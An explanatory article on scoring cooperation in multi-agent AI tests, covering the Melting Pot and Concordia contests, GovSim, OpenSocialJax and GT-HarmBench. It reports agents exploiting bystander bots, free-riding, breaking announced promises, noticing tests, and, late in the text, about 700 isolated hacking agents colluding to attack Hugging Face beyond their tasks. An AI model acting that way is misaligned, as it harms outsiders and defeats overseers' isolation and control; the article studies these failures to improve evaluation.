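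The published mean estimates show how the formula works. For the best entry from team 1, the contest's winner, the base chance is 0.837, reciprocity 0.416 and visiting 0.974. An entry from team 4 has a base chance of 0.806, with 0.834 for reciprocity and 0.518 for visiting. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following expected scores:

| Demands in the scenario | Team 1 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
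| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Visiting only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity and visiting | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Team 1 is ahead when the scenario makes no demand, but its expected score falls by half when the scenario demands reciprocity, while Team 4's barely changes. This pattern underlies the main finding of Tešić and colleagues that higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward.

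That explanation is plausible and fits the hand-written strategies, but the base chance is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demand is present, but their formula gives the expected score in that case as the base chance raised to the seventh power, which is why team 1's 0.837 becomes 0.29. In a scenario with one demand, the base chance is still a factor six times. Since most demands occur in only a few scenarios, an entry with high scores overall will almost inevitably get a high base chance, whether it earned those scores through cooperation, skill or aggression.

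The data also don't fully support the names of the abilities, because the model uses only focal returns and has no information about how the bots fared. Team 1's visiting ability of 0.974 means that its agents earned a lot as visitors, but visitors that seize their hosts' rooms could get the same estimate as visitors that live peacefully beside their hosts.

Ability estimates are also uncertain when only a handful of scenarios demand the ability. For the best team 1 entry, forgiveness could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.65 and 0.97. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that removing the demands that went with higher scores may have discarded relevant abilities. A "no demand" scenario might still reward cooperation, because the term means only that none of the seven remaining labels applied.

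The model predicted scores poorly for several entries, and for those from teams 11 and 12 it did no better than always guessing the entry's average. The researchers therefore interpreted only profiles for which the model explained more than 25% of the variation in scores, which can still leave almost three quarters unexplained. The model also did not account for which game was being played. In the contest report's earlier analysis, Clean Up and Territory: Rooms were among the three features that best predicted a score, so differences between games could be mistaken for differences in ability.

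The reanalysis shows that a single average hides very different strengths. It does not establish whether the winners harmed anyone, which would require the bots' returns and a record of events.

### Did the contest measure what it announced?

The organisers can fairly reply that the ranking followed rules AIcrowd had published in advance, which specified focal per-capita return as the measure and let entrants develop their agents by any method. The winning programs also dealt successfully with unfamiliar bots in the final. Recognising trustworthy partners is a useful social skill, since a player that meets an aggressor in Territory: Rooms benefits from knowing who will help it.

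This defence justifies the prizes but not the interpretation of the result. On its contest page, AIcrowd also told entrants that "success requires demonstrating true cooperative intelligence". The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. It adds that agents must cooperate to get a high return in the contest's settings. The winning strategy in Territory: Rooms is evidence against that claim.

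Trivedi and colleagues say they chose scenarios in which agents could achieve their goals while promoting social welfare. This rules out games where one player's gain is always another's loss, but an agent can still earn even more by harming others, so it is a mistake to infer that agents must promote social welfare to achieve their goals. The report defines social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, including the bots', but leaves the bots out of the score.

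The organisers could have anticipated the problem, because Leibo and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that testers check the background return for "side effects", meaning harm to the wider population that does not affect the focal players. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2022. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended using several welfare measures and ranking teams separately in each game. Separate rankings would have shown the winner's weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only a welfare measure that includes the bots would count the bots' losses in Territory: Rooms. The organisers planned to apply these lessons to a successor contest, the subject of *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

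### Testing for harm to background players

A tester can look for this kind of exploitation in three steps. All numbers in the examples below are invented.

1. **Run a reference without the tested agents.** Fill their places with more bots of the same kind, so that the number of players stays the same. The harm per bot is the bots' mean return in the reference minus their mean return beside the focal players.
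2. **Vary the number of familiar partners.** Repeat the test with one focal player, then two, then four. A lone focal player has no members to recognise, so harm that depends on teamwork should appear only when it has company.
3. **Disguise group membership.** Make strangers look like members, or members like strangers. If the agents' conduct changes with the disguise, they are treating players according to group membership.

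For a game like Territory: Rooms with nine players, the results might look like this:

| Run | Focal players | Focal per-capita return | Background per-capita return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | – | 100 | 900 |
| One focal player | 1 | 104 | 99 | 896 |
| Two focal players | 2 | 125 | 88 | 866 |
| Four focal players | 4 | 150 | 52 | 860 |
| Four, and the bots copy the members' signal | 4 | 102 | 97 | 893 |
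| Four, with the signal blocked | 4 | 61 | 70 | 594 |

The agents do best by the contest's measure in the run with four focal players and no disguise. Each earns 50 more than a bot in the reference, for a total gain of 200. But the five bots lose 48 each, a total of 240, so the group as a whole is worse off by 40.

The harm rises from 1 per bot with one focal player to 48 with four. Four strong invaders would do more damage than one even if each acted alone, so this rise alone doesn't prove that the agents recognise one another. The disguised runs show that they do. When the bots copy the signal, the attacks nearly stop and the harm falls to 3. When the tester blocks the signal, the focal players mistake one another for strangers and fight, so their own return falls from 150 to 61. The bots then earn 70 instead of 52, which is still less than in the reference.

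The tester doesn't always need to know the signal to copy it. If the focal players start with a fixed routine, the tester can record their opening moves and have the bots replay them. If a greeting depends on who comes into view, the tester needs a bot that can respond to it. To block a signal, the tester can replace the relevant actions with harmless ones or give all players the same colour. This may also disrupt useful behaviour, so a fall in the focal return alone doesn't prove exploitation. The evidence is convincing when the event record also shows focal players attacking one another while the signal is blocked, and copying the signal protects the bots.

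The choice of reference can change the verdict. Consider a Clean Up scenario with three focal players and four bots that clean only after somebody else has started:

| Who joins the four bots | Return of each joining player | Return of each bot | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more bots of the same kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The tested agents, which start the bots and then eat | 200 | 20 | 680 |
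| Players that share the cleaning | 100 | 100 | 700 |

Each bot's return is 20 higher with the tested agents than with more bots of the same kind in their place. It is 80 lower than with players that share the work, although the collective return is only 20 lower. A tester should report both comparisons, because both are needed to indicate that the agents create something valuable and keep most of it for themselves.

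Testers should report results separately for each kind of bot. The contest asked entrants to discourage harmful behaviour, so an aggressive bot that earns less beside the focal players may have met a good defence. Two of the public Territory: Rooms scenarios use bots that do nothing, and an attack on such a bot cannot be self-defence. The bot's return may be zero even if no one attacks it, so the tester should count the hits on it instead.

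Resident scenarios require more episodes because they contain few bots. If a single bot's return has a standard deviation of 40 between episodes, its average over 80 episodes has a standard error of about 4.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 6.3. A loss of 48 would be unmistakable, but a loss of 5 could easily be due to chance. The tester should decide in advance how much harm is acceptable and run enough episodes to detect it.

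## Running the test on language-model agents

The 2023 contest agents had either learned their games by playing them or followed programs hand-written for those games. A language model usually has neither preparation. It reads a description of the situation, writes its action, and then reads the result. The welfare measures stay the same, but the tester now supplies part of the agent, because the prompt that explains the game also sets the model's goal.

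### Turning a game into text

OpenSocialJax, the pair of river and orchard games that Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, shows how much a tester has to decide. At every step, a program called a harness sends each model a map of the agent's surroundings drawn in letters, the rules the agent has discovered, what it has seen others do, and its own notes. The model replies with the number of an action and may edit one note. If the harness can't read the reply, the agent stands still for that step. A model that often gets the format wrong can therefore look like a free-rider, so testers should count invalid replies.

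In tests built with Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating social situations, a component called the Game Master decides what each attempted action leads to and describes the result to the players. Its judgement is therefore part of the rules, so a tester has to check it too.

The wording of the goal matters even more. Guo and colleagues told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count for it, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told models to maximise their own payout. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal in their public-goods game, and Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, worded the instructions for a shared fishery to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. An agent that exploits the group under the first two prompts is doing what the tester asked, so its choice is weaker evidence of the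 model's own tendencies than the same choice under the other two. Rates of selfish behaviour from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

### Wording and prior knowledge

*GT-HarmBench* directly measures how wording changes behaviour. Its scenarios present two-player games as stories, such as one about a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories and retested 14 models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, hardly reacted, while others lost 15 to 30 points. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas on average.

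The order of the options can also affect the results. In the benchmark's Coordination games, two players succeed if they pick the same option without talking. Models succeeded in 85% of cases when payoffs were shown, but shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 points, because part of their success came from a shared habit of picking whichever option came first.

The game may also have been in a model's training data. The Prisoner's Dilemma is in many textbooks, and Melting Pot's papers and code are public. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show whether the model reproduced the textbook answer or defected because the opponent had no backstory that gave a reason to cooperate.

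Guo and colleagues guard against memorised solutions by hiding rules. In OpenCleanup, each episode uses one of 57,657,600 possible sets of tool recipes, so a model can't simply recall the answer. It can still recognise the kind of dilemma it is in, and the prompt even names the game "Clean Up". A tester can check whether the model is relying on memory by keeping the familiar story but changing the payoffs so that the usual answer is wrong. A model that works from the payoffs should then change its choice.

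Models may recognise that they are being tested, which is a separate problem from recognising the game. *GT-HarmBench* used a language model to check the reasoning of ten tested models for signs that they had noticed the test and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples overall, and in no more than 2% for any single model. These low rates are reassuring, but the check would miss any awareness that a model did not write down.

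Testers should publish their full prompts, run each game in several wordings with the options in random order, and report the spread between wordings along with the average.

### Scoring by the share of cooperators

Every entrant in the 2024 Concordia contest, the successor to the Melting Pot contest, used the same small open model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants submitted only the code around it, which can manage the model's memory, do calculations or prepare what it reads. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 197 people took part and 25 teams reached the final evaluation. The organisers published their analysis in December 2025 as *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

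The contest had five text environments, which the organisers labelled in advance with the abilities they expected each to require:

| Environment | Situation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
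| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning a day's wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate a defence against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 hidden ones, with the tested agents as residents in some and visitors in others. The organisers first ranked all agents by Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a winner takes points from the loser and takes more for a surprising win. In the standard version, a lead of 100 points means that the leader should win about 64% of comparisons. The top five then played in scenarios with one another's agents to decide the overall winner. (The organisers' text also gives the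 number of finalists as six.)

Elo works well when raw scores are not comparable across scenarios, but it only rates agents relative to each other, so one agent would still come first even if they all cooperated badly.

The contest's protocol scores an agent by the proportion of all players, tested or not, who act cooperatively, whereas Melting Pot uses focal per-capita return. Suppose a tested agent joins four workers who all strike. If it strikes too, the share of cooperators is 100%. If it goes to work and still benefits from the pay rise, the share is 80%, but its own return is higher, so focal return would rank it above an agent that strikes. Under the contest's protocol, an agent also scores higher if it persuades others to cooperate, even if it earns nothing extra by doing so.

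The organisers chose this measure partly because it avoids adding up the payoffs of different people. But somebody has to decide beforehand which acts are cooperative, which is easier for joining a strike than for naming a price. The measure also leaves out how much anyone gained or lost, so a successful strike counts as full cooperation among the workers however much the boss character loses. The organisers also included some scenarios with hostile co-players, in which they wanted agents to avoid needless losses. A plain count of cooperators would be a poor guide there, because it would favour an agent that lets itself be exploited over one that protects itself.

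The average agent scored 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. The organisers report moderate success in negotiation and serious difficulty with persuasion and norm enforcement. In their statistical model, however, the negotiation label lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did each of the labels for persuasion, convention following, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

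The effects of the labels are hard to separate from those of the environments. Persuasion applies to every environment except Haggling, so its estimated effect is also a comparison between Haggling and everything else. Convention following applies only to Reality Show. Norm enforcement, which the organisers call "discouraging antisocial behavior", applies to only two environments, both of which also have the persuasion and calculation labels. The results are therefore better evidence of which situations were difficult than of why they were difficult.

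Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives a higher count, 15 submissions above the best baseline, presumably because it doesn't require a statistically significant difference. Several entrants also reported much better scores in development than in the final, which suggests they had fitted their code to the public scenarios. The organisers traced many failures to the model itself losing track of its goals, so the scores are weak evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

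### Depleting a shared resource

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five copies of one model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

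A full lake supports a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, the lake falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80. In the second month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would take in the third month. They catch 160 tons in total, compared with the 600 they could have caught in a year.

The researchers tested 15 models of the time, with five runs in each of the three versions. Some of the results were:

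| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent | Equality (with 2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.91 |

Claude 3 Haiku's agents emptied the lake in the first month, but they took equal portions, so their equality score was as high as that of Claude 3 Opus's groups, which caught almost three times as much.

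The models did not necessarily fail because they were selfish. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, without any group interaction, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Success on this question correlated closely with survival in the full simulation. The question serves the same purpose as training one agent alone in an orchard.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody does that?" Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many could not work out themselves. Testing a version with the moral question but no number would show how much of the improvement came from the number.

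Anyone who reuses GovSim's measure of overuse should check its threshold. Piatti and colleagues define the threshold as the amount the whole group can take, but their formula compares it with a single agent's catch. Under the formula as written, an agent could take 40 tons from a full lake, four times its share, without counting as an overuser.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reruns the simulation from the published code, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study self-government. The survival rates from 2024 are for models that are now obsolete.

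Guo and colleagues tested eight much newer models on OpenHarvest, the orchard game in OpenSocialJax: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. A team of five copies of each model played five trials of up to 400 steps on each of three maps with different hidden rules. No team kept its orchard alive through a full trial. Every team did better than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did clearly better.

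Ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in GovSim, because the prompt states that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow, and its orchards lasted much longer than the others', with the longest survival in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded in their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

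Unlike OpenHarvest's agents, GovSim's could talk to each other, so comparing the two doesn't show whether models have become more or less cooperative since 2024.

### Free-riding on a public good

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with models trained to reason at length. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two institutions, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its institution's pool. Members of one institution could also spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. Agents couldn't talk, and they got new names each round, so they couldn't build reputations.

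| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
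| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, each contributed less on average than any of the ordinary models, and o1-mini's agents gradually stopped contributing. In its explanations, o1-mini described free-riding as the best strategy where nobody could punish it.

These data don't establish that reasoning itself causes free-riding, because the two groups of models differ in much besides reasoning. Within the o3-mini series, where only the effort varied, average contributions rose with more reasoning, although the high-effort version was also the most erratic. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and consistently contributed roughly half its tokens, whatever the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

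The last column also shows why a tester should measure more than contributions. Llama's agents contributed the most, but GPT-4o's earned more. Almost all agents of both models joined the institution with sanctions, where each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. Without any punishment, Llama's contributions should have produced a payoff of 40 + 0.6 × 18.7, or 51.2 per agent. The actual payoff was 4.4 tokens lower, probably because of punishment, which destroys 4 tokens each time. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and their payoff was within 0.2 tokens of the amount calculated from their contributions.

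OpenCleanup tests the same failure in a spatial game with current models. The effective number of cleaners fell over the five trials for every model but one, so the work became concentrated in fewer agents. The exception was the small Qwen3.5-4B, probably because it took longer to learn how the tools work.

The effects of this concentration varied by model. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning and returns high, which suggests useful specialisation. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which Guo and colleagues interpret as free-riding.

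A published prompt from a GPT-6-Sol game shows how an agent arrives at this. The agent had cleared no waste in the first two trials, and had eaten 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. Its notes for the third trial recorded which of the others did each cleaning job and its plan to let them clean while it harvested. By step 116, no apples were in sight and the four others were all standing in the orchard. The agent then set off to check the river.

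The agent's conclusion was reasonable given what it had observed. It saw that it collected more apples when it stayed in the orchard, but it could not see how many of those apples depended on the cleaners. A model can therefore drift into free-riding by learning from its own successes, without any change to its network or instructions.

### Teams of different models

Testing a model only with copies of itself can't show what happens to a cooperative model among less cooperative ones. Piatti and colleagues made a first attempt to test this in GovSim. Four GPT-4o agents had three simulated months to establish a habit of restraint, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The proportion of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, the average catch from 66.0 to 34.8 and equality from 0.94 to 0.72. In some runs, the original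 agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Guo and colleagues placed one agent from each of five of their eight models in the same game: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after it detected that another player never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less in the mixed team than it had with its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from the switch to mixed teams.

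A developer who compared these models by individual return in the mixed game would therefore rate Claude lower for the behaviour that kept the apples growing. Collective return alone would not show that one player was doing this work for the rest.

The orchard game ended differently because one agent can clean the river for all five but can't stop the other four from eating the last apples. Claude soon wrote that apples it left to regrow mostly went to others, and it stopped leaving them. Its return dropped to the level of the other models, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as those models did by themselves.

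With only three maps per game, small differences between models could be due to chance. The contrast between the two games is better supported, because it follows from the rules as well as from the results.

### One choice in a two-player game

Long games show how behavior develops, but they make it hard to tell why a model defects. *GT-HarmBench*, released in February 2026 and later revised, uses single decisions in games whose payoff structure is known. In the main test, two copies of a model each read the scenario from one player's side and choose an action. The score, called utilitarian accuracy, is the share of scenarios in which their choices produce the highest total payoff.

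Across 15 models and 1,535 scenarios, the average was 61%. It was 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% in Stag Hunt and 77% in Chicken. The spread between models was large:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |

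The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced many of the 15.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score for opposite reasons. Gemini usually cooperated in Stag Hunt, where the only incentive to defect is fear (the risk of cooperating alone). It usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which adds greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator), so greed led it to defect but fear did not. GPT-5.2 did worst in Stag Hunt. A developer would need a different remedy for each model but couldn't see that from the overall score.

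GPT-5.2 scored 31%, but an outcome counts as a success only if both copies cooperate, so the model could have cooperated in anywhere from 31% to about 66% of its individual decisions. The score also treats all failures alike, whether the players miss the best total by one point or by twenty.

The researchers also looked at the reasoning that four of the models wrote before choosing. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff appeared 27 percentage points more often before poor outcomes, and arguments about total welfare appeared 21 points more often before good ones. This is a correlation, so the written reasons may have led to the choice or merely accompanied it.

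### Messages and promises

Language models can also talk to one another, which can help or harm the group. In GovSim, removing discussion raised overuse of the resource by about 22% among the four models that survived most often. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

*GT-HarmBench* tested six models on games whose stories were changed to include messages, contracts or a trusted mediator. The mediator, which recommends an action to each player, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, messages raised the rate of mutual defection from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. When a model read that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight on, and so did the copy it was playing against.

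Shi and colleagues studied this kind of broken commitment in April 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen3 models in six short games with three to five players. The model reads the rules, what it has "publicly announced" and what the other players have announced. It then chooses its real action in private. The researchers call any departure from the announcement a lie and classify it by its effects, assuming that everyone else keeps their word:

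| Type of lie | Liar's payoff | Group's welfare | Frequency when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Stays the same or rises | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Stays the same or falls | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls | 19.3% |

The last column counts only situations in which the game allowed that type of lie. In some games, such as their public-goods game, every profitable lie hurts the group, so a model tested only there would seem more selfish than one tested where harmless lies are possible.

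Overall, the models broke their promises in about 57% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68%, and Qwen3-30B least often, at 29%. The lower rate for selfish lies suggests that many models gave some weight to harming others, even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payout.

"Win-win" can be a generous description. Take three players who need at least one volunteer. A volunteer gets 0, and anyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers. If nobody does, all three get −5. Suppose two players promise to volunteer:

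| What the two do | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promise | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| One breaks it | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Both break it | −5, −5, −5 | −15 |

Breaking the promise is a win-win lie under the study's definition because one volunteer is enough. But two copies of the same model are likely to reason alike, and if each relies on the other to volunteer, the group gets the worst possible result. The study's rates don't capture this risk because it tests one model at a time against fixed announcements. A tester can measure it by having copies of the model play every position.

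The researchers also assigned the promises rather than letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same situations. A model might take a commitment more seriously if it had chosen it. Most models broke promises without mentioning it, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model that wrote nothing about its promise may still have taken it into account.

### The same game under different scores

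The four-player pool from the first section shows how far these scores can disagree when the tested agent is one of the four:

| Score | All four contribute | Only the tested agent withholds | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent's return | 16 | 22 | 10 |
| Share of players who cooperate | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Collective return | 64 | 58 | 40 |
| Best total reached | Yes | No | No |

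Individual return is highest in the middle column, and every other score is highest in the first. The score in the last row is the same for one free-rider as for a complete collapse, so it suits large collections of short games better than a close study of one group. The share of cooperators distinguishes the two cases, but one free-rider lowers it by 25 points while lowering the collective return by only about 9%. If the tested agent had promised to contribute, its behavior in the middle column would also be classified as a selfish lie. Unlike the other scores, this classification separates an agent that misled its partners from one that never offered to help.

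In Clean Up, the share of cooperators can rise while social welfare falls. If a tester counts every non-cleaner as a defector, the measure penalises players for eating even when enough others are already cleaning. To use the measure in such a game, the tester first has to define cooperation by what the group still needs, so the right action depends on what the other players are already doing.

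## What a good welfare score leaves unmeasured

The scores in the previous section all describe what happens among the players of a designed game. An agent can do well on every one of them and still cause harm once people rely on it.

### Whether a point is worth the same to everyone

Collective return adds up the players' rewards as if a point were worth the same to each of them, which nothing in a game guarantees. The designer sets the size of each reward. Doubling all of one player's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that player, so the player's behaviour can't show which scale is right.

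Suppose Ann and Ben can finish a game with 30 and 10 points (outcome X) or with 18 each (outcome Y). The designer then doubles Ben's rewards:

| Measure | X | Y | X after doubling | Y after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 40 | 36 | 50 | 54 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Equality (with 2N) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Product of returns | 300 | 324 | 600 | 648 |

The better outcome changes under the first three measures, although neither player has done anything differently. The product, which underlies Nash welfare, is higher for Y both times because doubling Ben's return doubles the product for both outcomes. But the product depends on where each player's zero is set, and under the modified formula, which includes an added 1 and a shift, rescaling one player's returns can change the ranking.

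The same problem affects the version of Coins with unequal rewards. One player earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, and the high earner's defection left the collective return at 200. If each player's own coin counted as 1, a defection by either player would cut the total from 200 to 100. The defection looks harmless only because the high earner's points count at face value.

Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins denied that science could make such comparisons. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a society that respects its members' unanimous preferences must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities, but his result doesn't determine the weights.

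The Concordia protocol scores the share of players who cooperate instead of summing their returns. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* justifies this by restricting the test to situations with mutual gains. If everybody gains, nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's. However, where some people gain and others lose, deciding which acts count as cooperative involves weighing those gains against the losses.

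Equal weights are easiest to defend when all players face the same rules and the rewards stand for the same thing, such as minutes of travel time. In other cases, a tester can calculate how much one player's points would have to be worth relative to another's to change the result. If each of Ben's original points is worth w of Ann's, X is better when w is below 1.5 (30 + 10w > 18 + 18w). Someone who considers any value between 0.5 and 3 plausible can't use the sum to rank X and Y. When the rewards stand for people's time or money, the tester can ask those people what they would trade.

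### Harm to those outside the game

Welfare measures count only the players' returns, so losses to people or companies who aren't players don't affect the score. Cooperation among the players can even cause those losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this cooperation collusion when it happens in a competitive setting, such as a market, where it is unwanted.

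Imagine two sellers who pay 4 for each unit they sell. Sixty buyers value a unit at 12 and forty value it at 6, and each buys one unit if the price is below that value:

| | Sellers compete, price 5 | Sellers collude, price 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 60 |
| Sellers' total profit | 100 | 420 |
| Buyers' total gain | 460 | 60 |
| Total for everyone | 560 | 480 |

If only the sellers are players, collusion more than quadruples the collective return. If they split the profit evenly, equality is perfect too.

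Harm to outsiders also occurred in a real test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR documents agents joining despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents had also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A welfare measure covering only the agents could count such sacrifices as cooperation and would leave out the harm to Hugging Face. The test was not a mixed-motive game, and the counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on error-prone AI tools to analyse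 the records.

The background return that Agapiou and colleagues recommend leaves out effects on non-players, since the bots are players too. A tester can also add a bystander, which has a return but takes no actions. For example, a version of Clean Up could let players choose between a fast cleaning method that washes waste down to a village and a slow one that removes it. The fast method would give the players a higher collective return but reduce the village's return.

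A welfare score can include only the bystanders its designers thought of. Testers should therefore also record every attempt to act outside the permitted environment and report these attempts separately from the score, because rewards collected in the game cannot make up for an attack on someone outside it.

### The same conduct for different reasons

Returns depend only on what the players do in the situations that arise, so two policies that act the same way in all of those situations get the same scores, even if one cooperates out of concern for others and the other only to avoid punishment.

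Take the four-player pool from the first section, in which withholding always gains a player 6. Add a fine of 8 for anyone who withholds, and consider groups made up of four copies of one policy. The table gives their collective returns in three versions of the game:

| Policy | With the fine | Without the fine | Without the fine, multiplier 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes only when this raises its own return | 64 | 40 | 40 |
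| Always contributes, out of habit | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Contributes when this raises the group's total | 64 | 64 | 40 |

With the fine in force, all three policies contribute and nobody ever pays it, so even a complete event record would contain no punishment. Without the fine, the self-interested policy stops contributing, but the habitual policy and the one that aims for the group's total both still contribute. In the last column, the multiplier drops from 1.6 to 0.8, so each contribution reduces the group's total. The policy that aims for that total then stops contributing, while the habitual one continues.

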